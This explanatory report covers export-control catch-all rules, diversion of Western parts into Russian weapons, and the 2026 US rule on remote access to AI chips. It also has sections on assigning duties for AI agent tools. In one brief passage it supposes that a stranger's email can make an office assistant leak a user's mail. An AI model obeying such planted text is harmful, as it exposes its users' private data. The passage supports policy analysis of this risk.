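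A letter to one company does not bind its competitors. A second manufacturer that sells an equivalent gauge and has noticed nothing suspicious can fill the order until it receives its own letter. But letters are quick and can cover something that no list describes. In June 2026 Anthropic received one about two of its AI models.

### The European and Japanese rules

The EU's catch-all rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which replaced an older dual-use law. Article 4 covers unlisted items that are or may be intended for any of three uses: chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them; military use in a country under an arms embargo; or use as parts for military goods illegally exported from the EU.

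Military use includes building an item into a weapon and using test equipment in an arms factory. The article applies even if the buyer intends only part of a shipment for one of these uses.

EU exporters have different duties from American ones when they know or suspect something:

| The exporter | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| has notice from the government | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
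| knows of a forbidden use | Needs a licence | Must tell the authority, which decides whether to require one |
| only suspects one | Must resolve the red flag before shipping | Needs a licence in some member states |

Article 5 sets similar rules for unlisted surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter must notify its authority if it becomes aware of such a use through its own checks. When one member state requires a licence, the others have 30 working days to review the information, and can ask for up to 30 more in exceptional cases. If all 27 member states agree that similar sales need a licence, the European Commission publishes the details.

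Article 9 lets a member state restrict unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, including by drawing up its own control list. Under Article 10, other member states can use that list too. According to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), the Commission published a new collection of these lists in July. An item on the Dutch list, for example, needs a licence to leave Austria only if the Austrian authority has informed the exporter that the item may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

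Japan's catch-all controls also depend on what the exporter knows and what the government tells it. In October 2025 the trade ministry widened the controls aimed at conventional weapons, so exporters of certain unlisted goods now have to check uses and users in many more countries. The ministry can also require a licence for sales to Japan's most trusted trading partners if it suspects someone will send the goods on to a country of concern.

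### Differences between member states

Article 4 lets each EU member state decide whether an exporter with "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use needs a licence. In May 2026, 16 of the 27 required one, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), counting Belgium, where the requirement applies only in Flanders and Wallonia. Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland did not. If an Austrian and a German company both suspect that the same buyer makes missiles, the Austrian company needs a licence, while the German company needs one only if its authority requires it. The German company has to notify the authority only once it is aware that the buyer makes missiles.

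An earlier edition, the *Information Note* (2022), listed only eight countries. Part of the increase may reflect better reporting rather than rapid convergence. Italy, for example, changed from "no" in 2022 to "yes" in 2026, although the Italian law in question took effect in February 2018. The Netherlands changed from "yes" to "no".

The differences are greater for surveillance technology, where only ten countries, again including Belgium in part, require a licence on suspicion. The EU has one regulation and a common list, but it has not settled how much an exporter needs to know before it must apply for a licence.

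### Licences, refusals and penalties

Catch-all licences made up about 1% of all EU export authorisations in 2019, by both number and value. Member states issued 283 licences for unlisted items that year, worth about €339 million, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, published in 2021. They issued a further 190 licences, worth nearly €2 billion, under national control measures.

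The refusals are harder to interpret because the Commission's totals combine listed and unlisted goods. The table also draws on the Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)434* (2022) and its 2026 report on the same regulation.

| Year | Refusals of all kinds | Recorded breaches | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 603 | 144 | 24 |
| 2020 | 559 | 78 | 15 |
| 2024 | 487 | 270 | 144 |

In 2024 member states also authorised €3.2 billion of exports in a category called "other/non-listed items", more than nine times the 2019 figure for unlisted items. The two figures are not a reliable measure of any change in the use of catch-all controls, because the newer category may include other goods and the Commission changed how it collects data between 2019 and 2024. The Commission also acknowledged in its earlier reports that some member states did not collect all the data.

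Better refusal figures would still leave out the sales that exporters turn down themselves. If a company notices that a bakery wants a supercomputer and refuses the order, the catch-all has worked, but the order never appears in licensing statistics. A sale to a missile factory whose representative gave convincing answers doesn't appear either. We would expect low numbers if the rules deter most bad buyers, but also if exporters fail to notice them.

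Prosecutions at least show that the knowledge standard can be enforced. In 1998 IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty to supplying computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, when it had reason to believe the laboratory would use them in work on nuclear explosives. It paid a fine of $8.5 million. The laboratory's weapons work was well known, so the company's knowledge was much easier to prove than if it had sold to an obscure trading firm.

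In June 2006 GAO found that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had never systematically evaluated whether its dual-use controls protected national security and economic interests. The bureau measured how quickly it handled the first steps of a licence application, but it relied on intelligence reports and anecdotes to judge whether the controls were working. After the September 2001 attacks, it reviewed the system and decided that no fundamental change was needed, but it kept no record of how it had reached that conclusion.

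The bureau had also not fully analysed which dual-use goods left the country. This gap is especially serious for catch-all controls, because most exports under the bureau's rules need no licence, and exporters are supposed to notice the red flags in those sales.

GAO also checked the bureau's watchlist of about 50,000 names, which officials used to screen licence applications. The list lacked 147 parties that had broken export laws or were known terrorists, including five that the bureau had barred from exporting. Because of a computer limitation, the system would not have automatically screened some parties in at least 1,187 applications over eight years. Commerce disagreed with the findings, but GAO stood by them. The audit is 20 years old, so the bureau may have fixed these problems since.

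### Vagueness, burden and intelligence

Exporters originally complained that the rules were vague. A list entry gives a number that an engineer can check, such as an accuracy of 130 pascals, but "high probability" has no such number, so two careful people can read the same unusual order differently. Officials have responded with lists of red flags, answers to individual questions and letters. In 2024 the European Commission also published step-by-step guidelines for exporters of surveillance technology. These make the rules easier to follow, but an exporter who sees a red flag still has only a reason to ask questions, with no standard for which answers are good enough.

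Catch-all rules also burden honest companies. Suppose an exporter receives 10,000 orders, of which 10 are for weapons programmes. Its checks flag 8 of the 10, which would be very good, and wrongly flag 2% of the other 9,990. Staff then have to investigate about 208 orders to find the 8 bad ones. A large manufacturer can pay for a compliance department, but a small one may stop selling to certain countries. A dishonest exporter can ignore the flags and hope that nobody can prove what it knew.

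Nilsson conceded that catch-all controls had at times burdened government and industry, but he argued that they would greatly help to slow the spread of weapons if all responsible countries adopted them. He was speaking for the department that ran the controls and gave no figures for their effect. The case for them is still good, because the alternative would be to list every pump and switch that a weapons maker might use, which would burden honest companies much more.

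Catch-all rules need many countries to take part, so uneven use matters. A buyer refused by a strict country can try a more lenient one. EU states must tell each other and their customs authorities about the licences they require under Article 4. But a state can withhold details it considers too sensitive, which may happen most often when they come from intelligence.

Finally, a letter depends on the accuracy and completeness of the government's information. Officials cannot warn anyone about a front company they have never heard of, and if they are wrong, an innocent buyer may lose a supplier without learning why. Defenders can answer that the government would need this intelligence under any system, and that a letter at least lets it act on a secret without publishing it. Russia's use of unlisted Western parts in its weapons has since tested this approach on a much larger scale.

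### Who knows what about an agent

The exporter knows about the gauge, the buyer knows about the plant it is meant for, and the government may know about the buyer. Knowledge about an AI agent is also divided, though somewhat differently.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, tool descriptions and tool results, if it runs the model | Which actions the deployer's software blocks |
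| Tool maker | Calls to its own tool, if it runs the server | The agent's purpose and its other tools |
| Deployer | The purpose, the permissions and the full list of tools | The code of a remote tool, and how the model will behave in untested cases |

A provider that runs the model may know more about the combination of tools than an exporter knows about a buyer's plant. It receives the tool descriptions with each request, so it could detect that an office assistant has both a mailbox and a browser. If the deployer runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the provider receives none of these requests.

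Suppose a law required each party to act when it knew, or should have known, that an agent was likely to cause serious harm. For the provider, a warning sign like the bakery's computer might be a customer who says an agent is for planning recipes but connects it to tools for breaking into networks. The provider would have to ask for an explanation, and suspend the account if the answer made no sense.

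A tool maker would have to look for odd patterns in the calls it receives. If a payment tool normally handles ten invoices a day for a customer and suddenly receives a thousand, its maker could hold the payments until a person confirmed them. The maker would not have to find out what other tools the agent had, just as an exporter who sees no red flags does not have to inspect the buyer's factory. The maker of a tool that runs only on customers' computers would see no calls, so it would have to do almost nothing under this duty after the sale.

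The deployer would have the heaviest duty because it knows what the agent is for and can change its tools and permissions. It would have to check whether the agent's access fits its job, and investigate if, say, a scheduling assistant starts reading payroll files. The deployer could not avoid this duty by refusing to keep logs, because US export rules treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

That principle is harder to apply to a provider. Some providers promise business customers not to keep their prompts. This protects trade secrets and personal data, but the provider also learns less about misuse. Export law is little help in deciding whether such a promise is good privacy practice or wilful blindness, because an exporter does not normally read its customers' correspondence. Lawmakers would have to say which checks a provider must make before it deletes the data.

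The larger problem is that catch-all controls depend on a forbidden purpose, and the deployer of an office assistant has none, even if a stranger's email makes the assistant leak mail. Suppose one in 1,000 assistants with a mailbox and a browser leaks mail each year. A provider that serves 50,000 of them can expect about 50 leaks. But the chance for any particular assistant is only 0.1%, far below a "high probability", so the provider would have no duty to act on any of them.

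A more useful duty would apply when a deployer knows about the combination itself. A deployer that knows its agent can read private data, receive text from strangers and send information out would have to remove one of these abilities or add a safeguard, even if the agent's purpose is innocent. By reading its list of tools, a deployer could often spot combinations that security researchers have already described, but it would be unfair to expect it to discover a new dangerous combination among twenty tools.

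For new combinations of tools, a rule triggered by notice would work better than one triggered by knowledge. A provider or regulator that learned of a new combination could warn the deployers whose agents had it, who could then no longer claim ignorance. The provider could find many of these combinations from the tool descriptions in its traffic. Unlike an is-informed letter, which the government can send privately to one company, such a warning might have to go to thousands of deployers at once. Attackers would probably read it too, so deployers would need to act within days.

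## Weapons built from unlisted parts: Russian drones and missiles

Russia's Orlan-10 drone finds targets for artillery. It has a Sony camera mounted on an American company's motor, a Japanese engine, and a flight controller built around a Swiss company's chip. None of these parts can direct a rocket by itself, but together they make a drone with a range of up to 120 kilometres, whose crew can send a target's coordinates to a rocket battery. Byrne, Somerville and colleagues (2022) reconstructed this chain in *Silicon Lifeline*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

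A control list that named every such part would cover many ordinary cameras and engines, so stopping a weapon like this depends heavily on catch-all rules. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, investigators have taken apart hundreds of captured and wrecked weapons, and their findings are an unusually good record of where unlisted parts ended up.

### Parts found in the wreckage

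Byrne and colleagues studied 27 Russian systems, including cruise missiles and radios, and found at least 450 different foreign-made components. At least 80 were under US export controls; the other 370 or so, about four-fifths, apparently were not. HeraldLIVE's *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022), a Reuters report on the study, adds that exporting the controlled chips to Russia had required a licence since at least 2014. Many of the other parts cost a few dollars and are also used in goods such as microwaves. So Russia obtained controlled parts despite the list, and no rule about buyers or uses had stopped it from getting the others.

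The four-fifths figure is a share of part types, so it doesn't measure how much each part matters. A missile may depend on one controlled chip that no cheap part can replace. But the cheap parts probably mattered too, because Russian companies could use a foreign component only after showing their defence ministry that no domestic alternative existed.

*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), written with Conflict Armament Research (CAR), covers a larger sample of 3,211 components. CAR is a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones and traces their supply chains. Russian makers produced 36% of the sampled components from Russian missiles and 7% of those from Russian drones. CAR also examined nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed 136 attack drones, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself. It could identify the maker of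 more than 1,400 of them, and all but 15 were foreign. These figures exclude components that burned or went missing before investigators arrived.

Ukraine's own counts are larger. By January 2024, its anti-corruption agency had recorded 2,797 foreign parts, 72% of them from American companies and 4% from Chinese ones. By August 2026, its military intelligence agency had identified 5,816 foreign parts in 202 weapons systems, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026). These totals can grow because investigators open more weapons, so they are poor evidence that Russia has become more dependent on foreign parts.

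### What the sellers knew

CAR sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests asking where particular parts had gone. The companies often replied that the part had needed no licence when they sold it. CAR found no evidence that any manufacturer had known about the military use beforehand, and a catch-all rule usually depends on that knowledge.

An EU company whose relay was found in a North Korean missile fired at Ukraine said it could not have known the part would end up there. It had sold the relay through several distributors for many civilian purposes. The parts had no serial numbers, and the company could not track later sales, some of which took place online.

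In another case, an EU company legally sold components to a distributor in Hong Kong, and CAR later found two of them in North Korean missiles. The paperwork listed wholesalers in China as the end users. Wholesalers resell what they buy, so this was a warning sign, much like an order that lists a freight company as the final destination. One of the wholesalers had also taken part in China–North Korea trade shows since at least 2009.

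CAR found that parts were usually diverted at the distributor stage, and that hundreds of supply chains led back to a handful of large distributors. Far more companies operate further down the chain. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Are Assembled Almost Entirely From Foreign-Made Parts* reports that 178 companies, mostly registered in China and Hong Kong, made at least 672 shipments of sanctioned European components to Russia between January 2024 and March 2025, or about four each on average. Blocking one of these companies would have stopped very few shipments, so the large distributors look like a much better place to check.

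The EU's catch-all rule covers military use in a country under an arms embargo, but Hayes points out that the legal definition of an arms embargo excludes the EU's embargo on China, because that embargo predates the EU. CAR adds that the rule works poorly when a buyer changes the stated use after delivery, because it emphasises where the end user is.

### The Common High Priority List

In 2022 the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and their partners first responded by banning or restricting exports to Russia of many ordinary components, including chips, instead of relying on the catch-all for direct sales. Exporters no longer had to guess whether a Russian buyer made household appliances or weapons. But they could still sell the same chips to buyers in Hong Kong or Turkey, and for those sales they still had to work out what the buyer would do with them.

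The second step was to tell exporters which goods to worry about. Britain published a list of Western items critical to Russian weapons in May 2023. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security published a list of 38 categories agreed with Britain, the EU and Japan. It later added seven, and five more in February 2024 brought this Common High Priority List to 50. The list focuses on the goods that investigators most often find in weapons, along with the machines that make and test them.

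| Tier | Goods | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Russia makes few, and few countries can supply them |
| 2 | Other electronics, such as radio and satellite navigation parts | Russia may make some but prefers Western ones |
| 3.A | Further electronic components | More countries supply them |
| 3.B | Mechanical and other parts | Bearings and optical components |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Used to produce circuit boards |
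| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Used to cut precise metal parts |

Each category is a six-digit customs code that traders already use to declare goods. Code 854231, for example, covers processors and controllers. It has no performance threshold like the one for pressure gauges, so it covers the chip in a toy as well as the chip in a missile. The code is a crude way to identify dangerous goods, but customs officers and banks can use it without an engineer's help.

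CAR compared the list with components from the Shahed drone, a North Korean ballistic missile and Russia's Kh-69 cruise missile. Fewer than 10% of the components fell outside the list. Governments chose the list's codes with Russian weapons in mind, so this is a weaker test than it sounds, but it does show that 50 codes can cover most of the components in these weapons.

The list creates no licence requirement, because sanctions and control lists already cover the goods on it. Governments used it to direct three kinds of checking:

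- **Customers.** US officials advised exporters to collect more information before selling goods under the nine highest-priority codes. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*, they supplied a sample form for the customer to certify.
- **Payments.** In October 2024 they advised banks to look harder at export transactions with red flags, as BakerHostetler's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2025) describes. A bank may see a payment even when it passes through a country whose customs officers would let the goods through.
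- **Contracts.** Since March 2024, EU exporters of priority goods have had to include a clause that forbids the buyer to re-export them to Russia, unless the buyer is in a partner country such as Japan. The contract must provide a remedy if the buyer breaks the clause, and the exporter must report any breach it learns of.

A contract clause gives the exporter a claim against its own customer, but it may be of little use against the fourth company in the chain, which never signed the contract.

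This checking is expensive for a company that sells small batches of cheap parts to many buyers. Hayes says the list is meant to make companies worry more about prosecution than about losing a sale. He writes that breaching the list is not itself an offence in Britain, but that officials there already use it as a "back-door route to enforcement", asking exporters to prove their diligence under threat of prosecution for breaking sanctions. He thinks this can be unfair to companies that are mostly trying to comply.

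### How far imports fell

The best measurements come from the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) tracked the 45 codes then on the list, using records of individual Russian import transactions.

| Period | Average monthly imports | Change from the first period |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion | |
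| March to July 2022 | $0.57 billion | −45.5% |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion | about zero |
| January to October 2023 | $0.93 billion | −10.0% |

Even the 10% fall may appear only because Russia stocked up before the invasion, importing $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021. Without that quarter, the average for the first period would be about $0.89 billion a month, and imports in 2023 would be about 5% higher than that.

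The goods reached Russia by new routes. In 2023, companies in China made 38% of the final sales by value and companies in Hong Kong made 31%. Only 5% of the goods were shipped to Russia directly from countries that had imposed the controls, but companies based in those countries produced at least 44% of them. Many of these producers had factories in China or Malaysia, so their goods could reach Russia without passing through Western customs.

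KSE's newer figures look much better for the controls. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found in April that the value of Russia's imports of the 50 priority goods had been down by more than half for an extended period. China's share had risen from 25–30% before the war to about 75%.

The two studies use different data, so their figures don't form a continuous series. Detailed Russian customs records became incomplete after 2023, so the newer study adds up what other countries say they exported to Russia. The United Arab Emirates publishes no such data, and Kazakhstan's stopped in February 2024. Countries also have a reason to hide this trade, since it could bring sanctions on their companies. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts evasion. Imports clearly fell for about five months in 2022 and had recovered by the end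 of that year. They have probably been lower since 2023, but it is uncertain by how much.

The results also vary by type of goods. Russia had the most trouble replacing tier 1 chips, which it used to buy mainly through the Netherlands. Hong Kong became the largest supplier but did not make up for the lost Dutch shipments. Bearings and optical parts were easier to replace, and imports of them probably fell little, because Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand filled the gap.

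Machine tools are the only tier in which imports have grown, partly because governments were slow to act. The EU did not restrict computer-controlled machine tools until December 2023. In the first ten months of that year, Russia's monthly imports of these machines from 38 leading makers were 88% higher than before the invasion.

### What Russia pays

Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) added prices to the July edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*. For each priority good, they divided the price per item Russia paid by the price other buyers paid. They capped extreme prices and averaged the results by quantity. In 2025 Russia paid Chinese sellers about four times as much as China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. Across all of Russia's suppliers, however, the premium over the world price stayed below 50% for most of the war and has recently declined.

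The second figure is a better guide than the first to what the controls cost Russia overall. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller quantities. Customs codes are broad, so a higher average price can also mean that Russia now buys more advanced chips under the same code. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about cause.

Other evidence points to higher prices. Bilousova and colleagues found that the price of Analog Devices chips in Russia had risen 2.2 times, and that of Texas Instruments chips 2.6 times. Up to five intermediaries handled such goods and each took a margin, which raised prices, though general market trends also contributed. A further study, reported in Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, found that between 2021 and 2024 Chinese export prices rose by 87% for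 goods going to Russia and by 9% for similar goods going elsewhere. A worldwide price rise would have affected both groups, so most of the difference must come from something particular to Russia, such as the controls or its growing wartime demand.

The best evidence that a single measure worked comes from India. Russia's imports of tier 3.A electronics from India rose from at most about $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July, a senior US Treasury official had reportedly written to India's banking association to warn banks about payments for such goods. The timing of the fall fits this warning much better than any change in Russian demand. Russia may have bought some of the same goods elsewhere, so its total supply probably fell by less.

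### Failure, or a tax on the war?

US Senator Richard Blumenthal called the American controls "lethally ineffective" at a hearing covered by TechTarget, citing the American parts in Russian weapons. Russia's output supports this view. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed drones in October 2025, according to *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Cheap drones are especially hard to stop with controls that work by raising prices. CAR's sample contained about 100 components per Shahed. If each cost $10, the components for 5,300 drones would cost $5.3 million, or about 0.6% of Russia's monthly imports of priority goods in 2023. At four times the price, they would cost about $21 million. Some chips cost far more than $10, and CAR did not recover every part, but Russia could pay even a bill ten times as large. Russia's total imports of priority goods could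 therefore fall by half without reducing drone production.

Defenders of the controls reply that Russia's imports should be compared with what it would have imported without them. Russia was rapidly expanding its arms factories, so even level imports would suggest that the controls had some effect. In 2023 the KSE Institute also reported that Russia lacked some advanced components and that its replacements were not always as good. But some Western companies would have left Russia anyway, and nobody can observe how much Russia would have bought during the war without export controls.

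The evidence for delay is weaker than the evidence for cost. One Shahed drone that fell in Ukraine in April 2023 contained a converter made that January by a company based in China. Western export controls could do little to block such a part.

Under pressure, Russia may also be rapidly replacing foreign parts with its own. In one Kh-69 missile from 2024, 29% of the components made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 94% of those made in 2024. Shipping times could explain part of this difference. The factory assembled the missile between April and June 2024, so a foreign chip made that year would have had only a few months to pass through intermediaries.

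The controls seem to have made Russia's weapons more expensive and some of its best chips harder to get, without stopping production. Catch-all rules explain only part of this effect, because much of the pressure came after governments had named the goods and warned the banks. Hayes thinks it is too early to judge the priority list. He proposes a broader end-use rule that would also apply when an exporter has reason to suspect a forbidden use, but concedes that it would not cover parts made in countries outside the system.

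### A priority list for agent tools

A list of priority tools for AI agents could start from incidents, as the Common High Priority List started from wreckage. Incident reports would need to give the agent's whole configuration, because a report that named only the browser through which data leaked would omit the mailbox it came from. The list would also need a shared way to identify tools. Customs codes were useful because traders already had them, but names don't reliably identify MCP tools, since two tools can have the same name and one tool can change while keeping its name. Codes based on function, such as reading private mail or making web requests, would avoid this problem but be as broad as the customs code for processors. Almost every agent would have something on the list, so the entries should be combinations of functions that have caused harm together. The list would also need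 frequent revision. The Common High Priority List grew from 38 codes to 50 in seven months, while the number of public agent tools has grown about 36-fold in little more than a year.

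## End-use rules for assembled computing systems

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for some chips based on the size of the computer they would go into. Its older thresholds applied to each machine as the maker shipped it, so in the 1990s buyers could avoid them by clustering office computers. The new rule applied to the finished system, including one the buyer assembled from parts.

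### A supercomputer in 41,600 cubic feet

The rule, section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations, dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a combined theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The volume is about that of a room 80 feet square and six and a half feet high.

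An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a chip or computer covered by certain entries on the control list will go into a supercomputer in China, or will help to run or repair one. Some of these entries are among the least restricted on the list, so a chip that could go to a Chinese office without a licence might need one to go to a Chinese supercomputing centre. Nvidia rates its H100, a data-centre chip that many companies have used to train AI models, at up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second. About 1,500 of them would meet the rule's definition of a supercomputer.

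Because of its volume limit, the rule covers only machines whose parts are close together. If a company put 60 petaflops in each of two buildings a few kilometres apart and connected them, the total would be 120 petaflops, but the rule would not apply because no space of the specified size would contain 100. The rule also depends on where the supercomputer is, so a Chinese company could rent time on one in Malaysia without triggering it.

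The rules on single chips also had to deal with buyers combining them. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security controlled chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower links to China. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of link speed. It also added a test of performance per square millimetre of chip, because buyers could otherwise have matched a restricted chip by combining several smaller ones.

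### How many chips reach the line

The 2023 update rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The 2 is there because manufacturers count this as two operations. So an exporter can multiply the manufacturer's figure for trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number.

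The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, but each number is twice as long, so the TPP is almost the same. For a group of chips, the exporter adds their TPPs, with no discount for the work of coordinating them. The MTOPS formula of the 1990s did include such a discount.

The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance). An Nvidia H100 rates 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold, and they would need 95 standard eight-chip servers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rate about 36,000 each, so about 334 would exceed it.

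The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, also counted chips by their total performance. Its exception for small shipments allowed each recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That limit would have applied to the chips a recipient bought, whereas the 12,000,000 threshold applies to the computing power certain customers can use, even if they own no chips.

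### The data-centre rule

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds exporters while the public is still commenting (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). Comments close on 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

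The rule adds section 744.24 to the regulations. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, needs a licence if two things are true:

- They know at the time that the chips will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for certain companies.
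- Those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The 12,000,000 can be at one data centre or spread across several linked ones. Data centres are linked if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Counting linked centres together reverses the bureau's approach in 2006, when it told exporters to leave out processors joined by ordinary networks. The table shows how the count works for chips rented to one Chinese company.

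| H100s rented | TPP counted | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 at one site | 11.1 million | No |
| 400 at each of two separate sites | 6.3 million at each | No |
| 400 at each of two linked sites | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 700 at one site, later raised to 800 | 12.7 million | Yes, after the increase |

In the third row, neither site would need a licence alone, and all of the risk the rule is meant to control comes from the link. The table has only one customer because summaries of the rule differ slightly on how to treat several customers. Morrison Foerster refers to compute provided to "companies", while EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) refers to "a company". The difference would matter to a site that rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese customers.

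The operator in the fourth row may have bought all 800 chips years earlier to serve a different customer, but the rule also covers later changes of use. US export law defines a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's use or user, so a chip can be transferred without leaving its rack. If an operator in Jakarta bought chips to serve Indonesian banks and now wants to rent them to a Chinese AI company, it needs a licence for the change once the total passes the threshold. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

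A seller cannot avoid section 744.24 by building covered chips into a larger product, because the section has no de minimis exemption. Morrison Foerster compares it to a see-through provision, since a covered American chip remains covered inside a foreign-made server, whatever the rest of the server costs.

Separately, the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the government considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control class for model weights.

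### Renting what one cannot buy

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to an official opinion from January 2009, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. The bureau repeated this conclusion in 2014.

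Companies used the opening. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was training AI systems for finance and science on about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At 36,000 TPP each, the chips total about 83 million TPP, seven times the new threshold. Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in South-East Asia. At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state had also sought access to restricted US technology, but this does not show that they obtained it.

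The government gave no figure for the total. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China could have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million. The institute projects 2.8 million a year later. The low end of the 2026 range is nearly 900 times the threshold.

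The evidence of diversion, in which chips physically go to a forbidden buyer, is less settled. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that the company is also suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies, which was generally lawful at the time. Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion.

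There is a case for the rule even if the Megaspeed allegations are false. A ban on buying chips achieves little if a company can rent the same chips and train the same model. The rule's threshold also seems reasonable for regulating training. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. Most companies that rent a few dozen chips to run a chatbot would be far below the rule's threshold.

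Splitting the work to stay under the threshold would also be laborious. To rent a million H100s in lots of 757, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected sites, which they could not easily use together to train one large model. A rule that counts network connections removes most of the advantage that clusters had in the 1990s, at least where officials can find the connections.

The threshold is a fixed number, and reaching it took less than half as many Blackwell chips as H100s. It will probably come under the same pressure to rise as the MTOPS threshold did, so it may not last.

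### Industry's objections

The rule has been in force for only about two weeks, and most published objections come from lawyers advising affected companies. Morrison Foerster advises clients to comment on the threshold and on how to add up linked sites. Large cloud companies routinely copy data between sites and shift work from busy sites to quiet ones, so an operator's sites in ten countries could count as one. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. That would make the count easier, but idle chips in one part could no longer take on extra work from the other.

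Another difficulty is deciding who has to know the end user. The chipmaker sells to a server company, which sells to a data centre, which rents to customers who may not have existed when the chips were made. The rule, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. A data centre can ask its customers who owns them, but a chipmaker mostly has to rely on the data centre's answers, much as makers of parts found in Russian drones relied on their distributors. Both have more difficulty when an independent reseller rents computing power and passes it on.

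The most legally contentious point is the treatment of past deployments. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to covered companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Some of them bought their chips when no licence was required and have transferred nothing since. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of such deployments "significant but contestable".

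Congress may have strengthened the objectors' case. The law behind the regulations authorises controls on the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, and renting out computing time is not obviously any of these. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau clearer power over cloud access, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief in favour of the bill, argues that existing controls do not clearly reach rented chips. A company challenging the new rule could ask why Congress would need to grant a power the bureau already had. The government could answer that section 744.24 regulates the chips rather than the rental. That is a good answer for new shipments and changes of use, but a weaker one for a service that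 continues unchanged.

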